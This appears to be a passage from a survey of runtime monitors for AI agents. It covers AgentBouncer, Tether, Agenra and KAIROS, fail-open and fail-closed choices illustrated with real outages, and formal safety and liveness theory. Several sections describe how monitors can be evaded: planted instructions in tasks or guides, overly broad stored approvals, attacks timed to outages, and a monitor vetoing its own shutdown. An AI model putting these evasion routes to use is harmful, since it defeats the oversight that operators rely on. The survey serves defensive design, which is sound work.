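Tether's proofs apply to the policy engine and hold only if the list of inferred actions is accurate. Users also have to trust the operating system's kernel, the tools that record system calls, and the software that holds back network requests. Random testing and an AI agent told to attack Tether exposed several gaps in the recording. Over three versions, the attacking agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero, though on only ten tasks. When a fixed program fails, engineers can usually find and remove the cause. They can retrain a learned monitor or reword its instructions, but it may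 still fail on a similar input.

### Leaving the doubtful cases to a model

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) also checks system calls, but uses a language model for those that its fixed rules don't cover. The operating system pauses each relevant call until AgentBouncer has decided. Its 60 rules permit operations that nearly every task needs, such as running standard system programs. AgentBouncer also reuses the model's earlier decisions from the same job. If neither a rule nor an earlier decision applies, the model receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation, and judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request looks, the more confident the model must be that it is safe.

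An average job involved 28,167 decisions, of which the arbiter made about eight. Joos and Pradel calculate that consulting it every time would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per job, instead of 25 seconds and less than half a cent. A language model alone would therefore be far too slow for complete mediation, but adding fixed rules and stored decisions makes complete mediation affordable.

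The researchers combined 340 attacks with real programming tasks. In one attack, a tool that offered to check the agent's work also secretly tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer refused only the deletion, so the tool finished its check and the agent completed its task. Attacks succeeded 99 per cent of the time against an unsupervised agent and 11 per cent of the time with AgentBouncer. When there was no attack, the agent solved 73 per cent of its tasks with AgentBouncer, about the same as when unsupervised. AgentBouncer wrongly refused something during 3.4 per cent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 per cent of those calls failed as a result, since many programs can keep working when denied a permission.

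The check also has to come before the action. Joos and Pradel tested AgentSentinel, an earlier defence that reviews events after they happen and shuts down the program responsible. In 24 of the attacks, the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel had shut the program down.

To see what the arbiter contributes, the researchers removed it and refused everything outside the fixed rules. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8 per cent of its tasks, mainly because it couldn't save its changes. This is good evidence that one strict list can't serve every task, but weaker evidence that agents need a learned judge. Tether blocked few harmless sessions with fixed rules after its researchers had set labels and permitted sites for each task, though a user who gives an agent a dozen different jobs a day is unlikely to do that work.

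AgentBouncer relies on the operating system's kernel, the installed system programs, the agent's own software and the company that runs the arbiter. The arbiter doesn't receive tool output, but planted text can still reach it through the task or the agent's explanation. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for other attacks. Two of the 36 successful attacks worked because a stored approval was too broad, the sort of error Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

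Agenra and Tether can reach a verdict without a model, but people have to work out in advance what the rules should say. AgentBouncer handles unforeseen cases better but lets through about one attack in ten. The fixed part of each system can make it very hard for an action to skip the check, but it can't ensure that the verdict is right.

### Why wrong vetoes are hard to correct

Requiring every action to pass the check stops attackers from getting around a veto, but it also stops users from getting around a mistaken one. To make sure Tether could monitor everything, the researchers used a stricter policy that refused background processes and all use of databases, although many ordinary programming jobs need both.

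Resistance to persuasion has a similar drawback. An agent can't talk auto mode's classifier into a bad decision, but it also can't point out that the classifier has misunderstood. AgentBouncer's arbiter does receive an explanation, but its refusals stay in force until the job ends, so an agent that later gives a better reason for the same request gets the stored refusal.

Agenra's handling of addresses shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a correction. If the directory returns two different addresses for Alice during one task, the core stops accepting either until the task is over. This protects against someone who alters the directory entry halfway through, but it also blocks both addresses if a colleague fixes a typing error in the entry during the task.

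Some denials are harder to lift by design. In Tether, Sistla and colleagues proved that adding a permissive rule to a policy can never cancel a denial by an existing rule. This protects existing denials if an attacker slips a permissive rule into a long policy. But a user who wants to remove a wrongful block has to find and change the rule responsible, because adding an exception won't work.

Loosening a rule can even create new wrongful blocks. Suppose an Agenra policy permits one deletion of file B and, further down the list, one deletion of file A. An agent can delete A and then B. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. The core always uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened one and leaves only the permission for A. The agent can no longer delete B after A, but it could delete A twice, which the developer never intended.

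Shivakumar and colleagues therefore built a check that certifies a policy change if the new version still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. They tested it on 51 changes they had written themselves. It certified all 21 that kept existing work intact and none of the 30 that broke something, typically in about a tenth of a second. However, the check does not test for new dangers. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two passes the check but also lets the agent send a second message, so somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

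### Who may overrule the monitor?

People can overrule a monitor by letting a single blocked action through, by changing its policy, or by switching it off. Misusing some of these powers could do much more damage than misusing others, so it makes sense to guard them differently.

Approving a single action is the least dangerous kind of approval. In Agenra, developers can require a reviewer's approval for particular calls. Each approval covers one exact call and works once, so an agent that produces identical text again needs a new approval. The reviewer can't approve sending Alice the raw report, because that would break the rule about confidential data, which only a policy change can lift.

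An override can also make people stop and think. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that someone has to follow before getting access, so that there is a chance for human judgement. For example, a monitor could ask users to type a reason before they override a block. OpenAI tracks how often users override Auto-review, which could help it find rules that block too much.

Changing the policy is more powerful, and it is hard to tell who can do it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, checking the list of people with access to a file isn't enough to find out whether a user called O'Hara can read it, because O'Hara may be able to change the list, or change who is allowed to change it, and so on. One solution is a hierarchy in which each permission is controlled by another, but then somebody at the top has the final say.

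Anderson expected the programs that update permissions to belong to the small, protected core of the system. AI monitors vary in how closely they follow this. Auto mode has a rule against the agent altering its own permission settings, but the classifier has to enforce it, so the protection is only as reliable as the classifier. AgentBouncer ran in a separate container that the agent's tools couldn't reach. Agenra gives the agent no function for changing the policy or issuing approvals, though it relies on other software to keep the agent's code away from the monitor. Such isolation is better protection because it doesn't depend on a model recognising a bad request.

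Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that important permissions need two keys held by different people, so that no single mistake or deception is enough to grant them. Agenra does something similar by requiring both the user's permissions and the application's to cover each action. Either side can then block an action alone, while unblocking it may need both. The extra delay is reasonable for an action that nobody can undo. If the action is easy to reverse, the risk may not justify waiting for a second person, so a single approval should usually be enough.

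The off switch needs the most care. Complete mediation, taken literally, covers even the command that switches the monitor off. A monitor that reviewed this command could veto its own removal, either by mistake or because it had picked up goals of its own. A different mechanism should therefore guard the switch, such as a physical key held by the operators, which the monitor can't block and the agent can't use. The switch should work much like the shop's emergency exit that Smith uses to illustrate fail-safe defaults, which people inside can use in an emergency but outsiders can't use to get in.

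Whoever holds the key can also remove everyone's protection, so the operators need a record of each use. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a clever attacker can erase records stored inside the system under attack, which is a reason to keep this record outside it.

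## What happens when the monitor itself breaks down?

If every action must pass the monitor and the monitor crashes or takes too long, the software around it still has to either block the waiting actions or let them through. A fail-closed system blocks them all, which stops useful work, some of it urgent. A fail-open system lets them all through, so harmful actions can happen unchecked and attackers have a reason to break the monitor.

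### What each choice costs

Suppose a service that runs agents is available 99.95 per cent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the service is down for about 4.4 of them. Now put it behind a fail-closed monitor that is available 99.9 per cent of the time. The agents can work only when both are up. If the two fail independently, the share of the time when both are up is

0.9995 × 0.999 ≈ 99.85 per cent.

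The agents are then down for about 13 hours a year, three times as long as before. If the service and the monitor share servers, some of their outages will overlap, which lowers the total, though never below the monitor's own 8.8 hours.

With a fail-open monitor, the agents would still be down for only 4.4 hours, but they would work unchecked for about 8.8. If the outages came at random, they would barely affect a monitor like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, raising its miss rate for overeager actions from 17 to about 17.1 per cent. But if a monitor missed only one harmful action in 10,000, ten out of every eleven harmful actions that got through would happen during an outage. Failing open therefore matters more for a good monitor than for a poor one. These figures assume that nobody times an attack to coincide with an outage or deliberately causes an outage, for instance by making the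 monitor reason for too long.

The blocking threshold gives a rough way to choose between failing open and failing closed. With the monitor down, the best available estimate of the probability that an action is harmful is the usual share of harmful actions. If that share is one in a thousand, failing closed is better only when a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a wrongful block. But an attacker may have caused the outage, so harmful actions are more likely than usual. Wrongful blocks also do more damage during an outage, because the other routes an agent would normally try are blocked too.

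### Three outages of security and policy checks

The best-documented failures of this kind involve ordinary security and policy software. None of the three systems below was a language-model monitor, though one used a machine-learning model to score web traffic.

Google Cloud's Service Control component checks whether each request from a customer's software is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a customer whose online checkout was failing, reproduces in full Google's report on the component's failure in June 2025. On 29 May, Google had added a new quota check that crashed if a policy contained blank fields. It released the code region by region, but no policy used the new check yet, so the flaw stayed hidden. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, Google added a policy with unintended blank fields. Its databases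 copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a "red button" that could switch off the new check, and they finished applying it within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large region, the restarting copies of Service Control all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the incident at nearly seven and a half hours. The outage affected Gmail, Google Drive and Spotify, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

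BTW Media reports that streaming and computing resources already in use weren't directly affected. The failure mainly hit new requests that needed the check. A similar outage would disrupt agents badly, since they may need a new verdict from the monitor for nearly every command.

Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, and to spread policy data gradually. Failing open suits a quota check, because a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour usually does little harm. Failing open would be much riskier for an authorisation check, because strangers might gain access to a customer's data. Separating the functions lets Google treat the two checks differently.

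Cloudflare's failure five months later was harder to diagnose. The company's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program, and website owners can use the resulting score to block visitors. The model relies on a file listing the traits, or "features", it should consider. On 18 November, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into this file (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, but the faulty file exceeded the software's limit of 200, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to the whole network.

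On servers with the newer version of Cloudflare's software, the program crashed and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. A fail-open rule would not have helped those websites, because the checker was still returning scores and nothing marked them as invalid. Designers can catch this kind of failure by regularly sending the monitor a few actions whose correct verdict they already know.

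The outage began at 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers initially suspected an attack, but eventually stopped the faulty files and put back an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06.

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, had failed more destructively in July 2024. Falcon blocks malicious programs on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch almost everything and start before most other programs. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a new file of detection rules for Windows on 19 July at 04:09 UTC.

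One of the new rules needed a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so neither the tests nor several previous releases had made Falcon look there. The program that validated new rules also assumed that all 21 inputs would be available.

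According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. These were fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. Many crashed and restarted repeatedly. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online. CrowdStrike added the missing safety checks, began releasing rules in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

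Falcon took down the computer it was protecting, so it failed neither open nor closed. A designer can choose between the two only if something outside the monitor keeps running to carry out the choice. An agent's monitor should therefore run separately from the agent, with other software watching for the monitor's reply. At Google and on Cloudflare's newer servers, requests stopped because the software hit errors it had no instructions for handling. Neither company had chosen to fail closed in such a case.

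AI monitors are just as exposed to most of these risks. In all three incidents, the immediate trigger was new data, which reached customers much faster than new code normally would. Cloudflare updates its feature file every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly. Companies that run AI monitors have the same reason to release a new rule or threshold quickly when someone finds a way past the old one.

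### When AI monitors go down

An AI safety filter has already had a similar outage. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models. According to Google Cloud (2026), the change caused certain requests to disrupt the service and reduce its capacity. For an hour and 58 minutes, business customers using any Gemini model through Google's Vertex AI platform received far more errors than usual. The outage also affected other products, including Google's own customer-support agent. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the old configuration and added capacity.

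The fault was in the filter, but it often kept Gemini from answering customers. Google's report gives no sign of an attack. Still, if particular requests can bring down a shared filter, an outsider who identified those requests could do so deliberately.

Microsoft has chosen to let the content filter in its Azure OpenAI service fail open. Its *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response includes an error message. A developer's software can check for this message and discard the answer, which in effect makes that application fail closed. A developer who doesn't know about the message will pass on unfiltered text. This arrangement is reasonable for text that software can inspect before anyone reads it, but it would work badly for an agent's commands, because the warning about a deletion would arrive after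 the deletion had happened.

Claude Code's auto mode mostly fails closed. Anthropic's *Error reference* describes what happens in three situations:

- If the monitor's model is overloaded, Claude Code blocks the action and advises waiting before another attempt. By then it has already retried up to ten times, with growing gaps between attempts.
- If the monitor returns a verdict that the software can't read, Claude Code also blocks the action. A second attempt usually works.
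- If the conversation has become too long for the monitor to process, Claude Code asks the user to approve the action. If no user is present, it ends the run, since the conversation would only get longer.

In all three cases, the agent can still read and edit project files because those actions never need the monitor's approval. A short outage therefore stops only part of the job.

The third situation can arise without a malfunction. Very long jobs are the most likely to become too long for the monitor to handle, and people also tend to leave them unattended. If a user is present, manual approval brings back the problem of inattention, though perhaps less severely if the prompts are rare.

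According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Unlike a denial, a timeout is evidence about the monitor rather than the action, so it makes sense to wait and try the same command again. An agent that mistook the timeout for a denial might abandon a good plan for a worse one, while the opposite mistake would lead it to keep repeating something dangerous.

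The distinction between timeouts and denials also matters for the limits on repeated denials. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, and Claude Code has a similar limit that ends unattended runs. If timeouts counted towards these limits, a monitor that was down for a few minutes could end an overnight run.

A user can tell Codex to retry an action that the reviewer denied, but the retry goes back through the reviewer. This stops a user from casually overriding a serious denial, but it also means the override doesn't help when the reviewer is down.

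### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to release policy changes in stages. CrowdStrike now tries new rules on a small group of machines, then on larger and larger groups, and pauses between stages to check for crashes or a jump in false positives. If its faulty update had gone to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In 2026 Cloudflare described a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually.

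Releasing changes in stages delays protection against new attacks, and it catches a fault only if the fault shows up early. Google had released its new code in stages, but the flaw couldn't appear until a policy used that code. Some faults in an AI monitor would be even harder to spot. Suppose a reworded rule doubles both of auto mode's error rates. In a trial on 10,000 calls, wrongful blocks would rise from about 40 to about 80, which is easy to see. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, misses would rise only from about two to about three, and they might all go unnoticed. A company therefore also needs to test each change on many actions it already knows are dangerous.

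A second remedy is to keep the previous version ready. In a plan quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Cloudflare said that its systems would respond to a corrupt configuration file by returning to a known-good state or passing traffic without a score. Returning to a known-good state is usually better for an AI monitor, because the old rules will still stop most of what the new ones would. This doesn't help if the servers are down, but a short list of fixed rules could then let the agent continue with a few plainly harmless commands.

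Companies can also run several copies of the monitor and use whichever is working. If each of two copies is down 0.1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of the failures come from something the copies share, such as a faulty policy, both will be down for at least 53 minutes a year. Google had copies of Service Control in every region, and they all failed because they received the same policy. To guard against this, companies need to update the copies at different times, so for a while the copies may give different verdicts on the same action.

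A system can also fail open for low-stakes actions and closed for irreversible ones. If the monitor is down, an agent could go on running a project's tests but not delete a database or send an email. But somebody has to sort the actions in advance, using rules that work without the monitor, which is easy for reading a file but hard for an arbitrary shell command. The safest course is to fail closed for anything the rules don't recognise, although the agent will then get less done. Failing closed is also only safe if the agent can stop where it is without causing harm, which isn't always true of a half-finished job.

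People also need to be able to repair or bypass a broken monitor without relying on it. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their control panel, because its login page used another Cloudflare check that had failed. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Cloudflare later planned emergency "break glass" access for such cases. This access would also be valuable to an attacker, so operators need to guard it as carefully as the monitor's off switch.

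### One monitor for many deployments

Suppose 1,000 companies each run their own monitor, and each monitor is down for 8.8 hours a year at random times. On average, one company is without its monitor at any given moment, and the chance that ten or more are without one at once is about one in ten million. If all 1,000 share a single monitor with the same reliability, each company is still without a monitor for 8.8 hours a year, but the outages all happen at the same time.

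Simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number spread over a year. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to another hospital, unless that hospital's computers have failed too. If a monitor shared by many customers fails closed, they all look for a substitute at once and may overload it. If the monitor fails open, an attacker can exploit every customer during the same gap.

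AI monitors are heading towards this kind of sharing. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on four of its plans, so a fault in its monitor could affect many users at once. Running the monitor on a different model from the agent gives only limited protection. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) records an incident on 25 February, before auto mode existed, that affected both models for more than two hours. An agent on Opus 4.6 and a monitor on Sonnet 4.6 could have had errors at the same time.

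Sharing a monitor also has advantages. A large provider can afford engineers who respond within minutes, and a single repair reaches every customer. Google's red button did this for Service Control in every region. Small companies that run their own monitors might each have more downtime than they would with a good shared one. A shared monitor may well be the better choice for a company whose agents only write code, but a separate backup is easier to justify for a hospital or a power company.

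A backup monitor from a different supplier may still fail at the same time as the main one. When Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai both went down, TechInformed reported. The two businesses have little in common, but both relied on Cloudflare. An outage at Google in June 2025 had also disrupted some of Cloudflare's own services. A company that wants an independent backup has to find out which other suppliers both monitors depend on.

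## What can a monitor guarantee if it can only say no?

A monitor that can only block actions can't make an agent finish its job, even if it checks every action, never breaks down and never misjudges. In the example of the old branches, it could guarantee that the agent never deletes a shared branch without permission, but not that the agent ever deletes the branches the user wanted gone. Computer scientists have proved fairly precise results about which guarantees blocking can provide and what a monitor needs in order to guarantee more.

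### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with each new state resulting from one action. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of runs that meet some requirement. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in that set.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which P is violated however the run continues. For example, "the agent never sends out the company's passwords" is a safety property because any run that breaks this rule does so at a definite point, and nothing the agent does later can change that.

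A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually sends the report." Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps can be continued into a run that belongs to P. Even after a thousand steps without a report, the agent could still send it on the next step, so the run never reaches a point where it has definitely failed.

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. For example, "the system eventually warns the patient" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, even though violating it could kill someone.

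Most real requirements combine the two kinds, as in "send the report, but never send the passwords". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. For any property P, let S be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can still continue into P. S is a safety property, because a run outside S has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into S. Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. L is a liveness property, because any finite beginning either can continue into P or has only continuations outside S, and both kinds of continuation are in L. The runs in both S and L are exactly the runs in P, because S contains all of P and the only other runs in L are outside S.

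Any requirement on an agent can be split into what the agent must never do and what it must eventually do, and a veto helps only with the first.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or could have done instead. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

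1. The monitor judges one run at a time, so whether a run is acceptable can't depend on what happens in other runs.
2. If the steps so far break the policy, the monitor has to stop the program even if a later step would put things right, because the program might end before that step. The policy must therefore be one under which a violation stays a violation, however the run continues.
3. The monitor can reject a run only at some definite moment, so every bad run must become recognisably bad after finitely many steps.

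A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. The policy "the agent eventually sends the report" does not meet them, because there is never a moment when the monitor should step in. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the report is never sent.

Schneider describes such monitors as automata, simple machines that move between states as they read the program's steps. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The same machine works for an agent that must not send anything after reading a secret. It has two states, "clean" and "exposed", and starts in "clean".

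| Current state | Agent reads a secret | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, move to "exposed" | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Halt | Allow |

Suppose the agent sends a status update, reads a secret, edits a file and then tries to send another update. The monitor allows the first update, switches to its "exposed" state when the agent reads the secret, allows the edit, and halts the agent before the second update. The monitor needs to store only whether the agent has read a secret, however long the run is.

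This works only if "sends a message" covers every way of getting data out, which is Anderson's requirement that programs can never skip the check. The rule is also stricter than its purpose, since it blocks the second update even if that update reports only that the tests passed. The company wants to keep outsiders from learning the secret from the agent's messages. Whether outsiders can learn it depends on whether the messages would have been different if the secret had been different, which means it depends on runs that didn't happen. By the first step of the proof, no halting monitor can enforce exactly what the company wants. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead. Even a monitor that applied such a rule perfectly would therefore make some wrongful blocks.

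A halting monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the database" is a safety property, because a wait of 61 seconds is a definite violation. But halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the wait can still exceed 60 seconds. If the limit were 60 of the program's own steps, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before the wait exceeded the limit, though the person waiting still wouldn't get access to the database.

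Claude Code's auto mode usually refuses a single action and lets the agent try another, rather than halting the agent. Schneider found that this variation doesn't let a monitor enforce more policies than halting does. Such a monitor still can't guarantee that the agent will choose a useful action next.

### The monitor that blocks everything

Blocking more than necessary never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that blocks every action enforces every safety property that holds when nothing happens. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, gives the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time. An algorithm trivially satisfies this rule if no process ever uses the resource.

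Suppose a company proves that its monitored agent never leaks a password, deletes a customer's data or spends more than its budget. The same guarantees would hold for an agent that did nothing. The proof is still valuable, but the company needs separate evidence that the agent is useful, such as the share of ordinary tasks it completes.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. Transparency rules out the useless monitor that blocks everything, even though that monitor is sound. In AI monitoring terms, a miss is a failure of soundness and a wrongful block is a failure of transparency.

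Even a monitor that is both sound and transparent doesn't guarantee that the task gets finished. Transparency protects only the good runs that the agent would have produced anyway, so if the agent gives up halfway, the task stays unfinished.

### Monitors that can hold or insert actions

Halting works badly when an action is acceptable only if another one follows. Ligatti and colleagues imagine a market in which a program may take apples and must pay for them, in either order. If the program takes apples before paying, a halting monitor must either let it continue, and risk that it never pays, or halt a program that may have been about to pay.

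An edit automaton, their more powerful kind of monitor, can both suppress and insert actions. When the program tries to take the apples, the monitor holds back that action but lets the program continue as if it had happened. If the payment comes next, the monitor releases both actions together. If it doesn't, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction, so the apples are never taken. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all.

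Insertion can also mean adding an action the program never attempted. The researchers' example is a San Francisco cable car, whose passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts the action of showing it to the driver. Showing the ticket again later does no harm. Inserting a payment would be riskier, since the program might then pay a second time.

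For runs that eventually end, the holding method can enforce any property that the empty run satisfies. The monitor holds everything back until the run so far is acceptable, and then releases it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to runs that may never end. It shows that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that the empty run is acceptable and a computer can check whether any given finite run is acceptable. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

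One such liveness property is that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor can enforce this by holding every action until the audit takes place, but this doesn't make the program perform the audit. If the program never does, the monitor never releases anything, and the policy holds only because a program that has done nothing needs no audit.

Sometimes the wait never ends, even though the program is behaving well. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens file 1, opens file 2, closes file 1, opens file 3, closes file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open. A monitor that waited for all the files to be closed at once would hold the program's work indefinitely.

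The two uses of insertion carry very different risks. A monitor that only delays the agent's own actions still can't send an email the agent never wrote, so most of the argument for low risk still holds. A monitor that adds new actions is itself an agent, and its errors can have any effect those actions can have. In the formal model, "insertion" covers both, so a claim that a monitor "can enforce liveness" may depend on a power that a veto-only monitor doesn't have.

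A monitor that holds an action must also make it appear to the program that the action has happened. This isn't always possible. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. The monitor can't hold the email until it has seen what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Delay can also change what an action does. An order to buy shares that is sensible today may be foolish tomorrow if the price has changed.

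### Supervisors that can only disable events

Control engineers have studied a different kind of veto in factories, traffic systems and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe a supervisor that observes events as they occur and can disable some that might come next, but can't force any to happen. Unlike Schneider's monitor, this supervisor has a model of everything the system could do.

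Some events, such as a machine breaking down, are uncontrollable, so the supervisor may have to block a harmless event to prevent a harmful one later. Suppose an agent can start a software update, and once the update is running, nobody can prevent a restart that disconnects customers. To rule out the restart during business hours, the supervisor has to block the start of the update. Ramadge and Wonham call a set of permitted behaviours controllable if an uncontrollable event can never lead out of it, and a supervisor can enforce only controllable sets.

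The designer also marks certain states as completed tasks. The system is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, it can still reach a completed one. This has to be a separate requirement, because a system can get stuck without anything forbidden happening. It depends on what could happen next as well as what has happened so far, so a monitor can't check it without a model of the system. Nonblocking is weaker than liveness, because it ensures that the agent can always finish but not that it will.

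*Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) acknowledges that in many cases the supervisor could prevent all violations by disabling every event it controls. The theory therefore looks for the maximally permissive supervisor, which disables as little as it can while still meeting the requirements. There is only one best answer, because combining two controllable sets of behaviours that stay within the rules gives another such set. To find it, an algorithm starts with all the behaviour the rules allow. It removes any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden state, and any state from which the system can't finish. Removing states can create new problems, so it repeats these steps until nothing changes.

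Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can open and close every door except one, which the cat can always use. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. Keeping every other door shut would protect the mouse but leave both animals with almost nowhere to go. Under the maximally permissive solution, either animal may leave its starting room first, and the supervisor then shuts the other one in until the first returns. The supervisor needs to distinguish only two situations, although the animals' positions can be combined in 25 ways.

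Two supervisors that each leave a way to finish can still cause a deadlock, in which no further progress is possible. Suppose an agent has to move a shop's orders from an old database to a new one, and two monitors check its actions:

- Monitor A blocks the agent from switching off the old database until the new one is running, so that customers can always place orders.
- Monitor B blocks the agent from starting the new database until the old one is off, so that the orders never end up split between the two.

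Both rules are sensible. With A alone, the agent can start the new database and then switch off the old one. With B alone, it can switch off the old one first and then start the new one, which causes a short interruption. With both, it can do neither, because each action has to wait for the other. The monitors enforce their safety properties perfectly, since nothing forbidden happens, but the move never takes place. If the agent can still do other things, such as rerunning tests, it may keep busy without finishing, which engineers call livelock.

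Ramadge and Wonham showed that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together if and only if every sequence of events that could begin a completed task under each one could also begin a task that both would let the system complete. The two rules here fail this test because doing nothing yet is a possible start under both, but they have no completed task in common. Safety properties are easier to combine. Schneider showed that several halting monitors running together enforce all of their policies. A company can therefore check each safety rule separately, but it can't find out that way whether the agent can still finish.

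Separate supervisors don't always conflict. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, three machines share a buffer for parts, and the rules cover overflow, underflow and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for the whole factory needs 96 states. A set of small supervisors, one for each rule, has exactly the same effect and is much easier to build.

Checking for conflicts becomes harder as the system grows. Ten machines with five states each have nearly ten million combined states, and Wonham and colleagues warn that coordinating local supervisors can take as much computation as designing a single supervisor for the whole system. If some events are hidden from the supervisor, there may also no longer be a single most permissive solution. AI monitors often work with partial information, because companies withhold some of it to protect the monitors from manipulation.

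An agent that runs arbitrary shell commands can reach too many states to check, so its designers can't prove that their monitors leave it a way to finish. They may be able to prove this for an agent with a dozen fixed tools and a known workflow. Where they can't, they can watch for stalled jobs and give a person the power to settle the conflict. In the database example, that person would have to decide whether a short interruption is worse than a few split orders.

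### Holding doubtful actions until there is more evidence

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that applies the idea of holding actions. The monitor, Kairos, can release, refuse or defer an action. A deferred action has no outside effect yet, but the agent carries on as if it had gone through.

In their example, an agent follows an online guide to set up a software project. An attacker has planted an instruction in the guide to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many honest projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. Kairos defers the installation and the agent continues working. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. Kairos blocks the attempt, which is good evidence that the script was malicious, and discards the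 script too.

The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no direct access to the real files or network. Everything it does to either has to pass through Kairos, whether it uses a tool or a program it wrote itself. Kairos first applies a written policy with three questions:

1. Does a rule forbid the action? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the action, such as an address or a command, come from a trusted source?
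3. May the data in the action go to that destination?

Kairos releases the action if the answer to both of the last two questions is yes, and defers it otherwise. For example, it would release a request that sends public data to an address in the user's instructions, but defer the same request if the address came from an email. An oracle, which can be a person or a language model, later decides what to do with the deferred actions. It receives the user's task, the record of what happened and the origin of each doubtful value. The oracle can't release anything that a rule forbids.

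How Kairos holds an action depends on what the action does. Like Tether, it writes file changes to a disposable layer. If a request would change something on another computer, Kairos withholds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply. That reply falsely indicates that the request went through, so Kairos is more than a veto-only monitor in the strict sense. If the oracle later refuses the action, Kairos discards the changes and tells the agent.

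The design guarantees that every action with an outside effect passes through Kairos, that none becomes irreversible before Kairos releases it, and that nobody outside observes the effect of a refused action. These are all safety properties, and a version of Kairos that never released anything would have them too. The researchers could measure whether Kairos releases the right actions, but they could not guarantee it.

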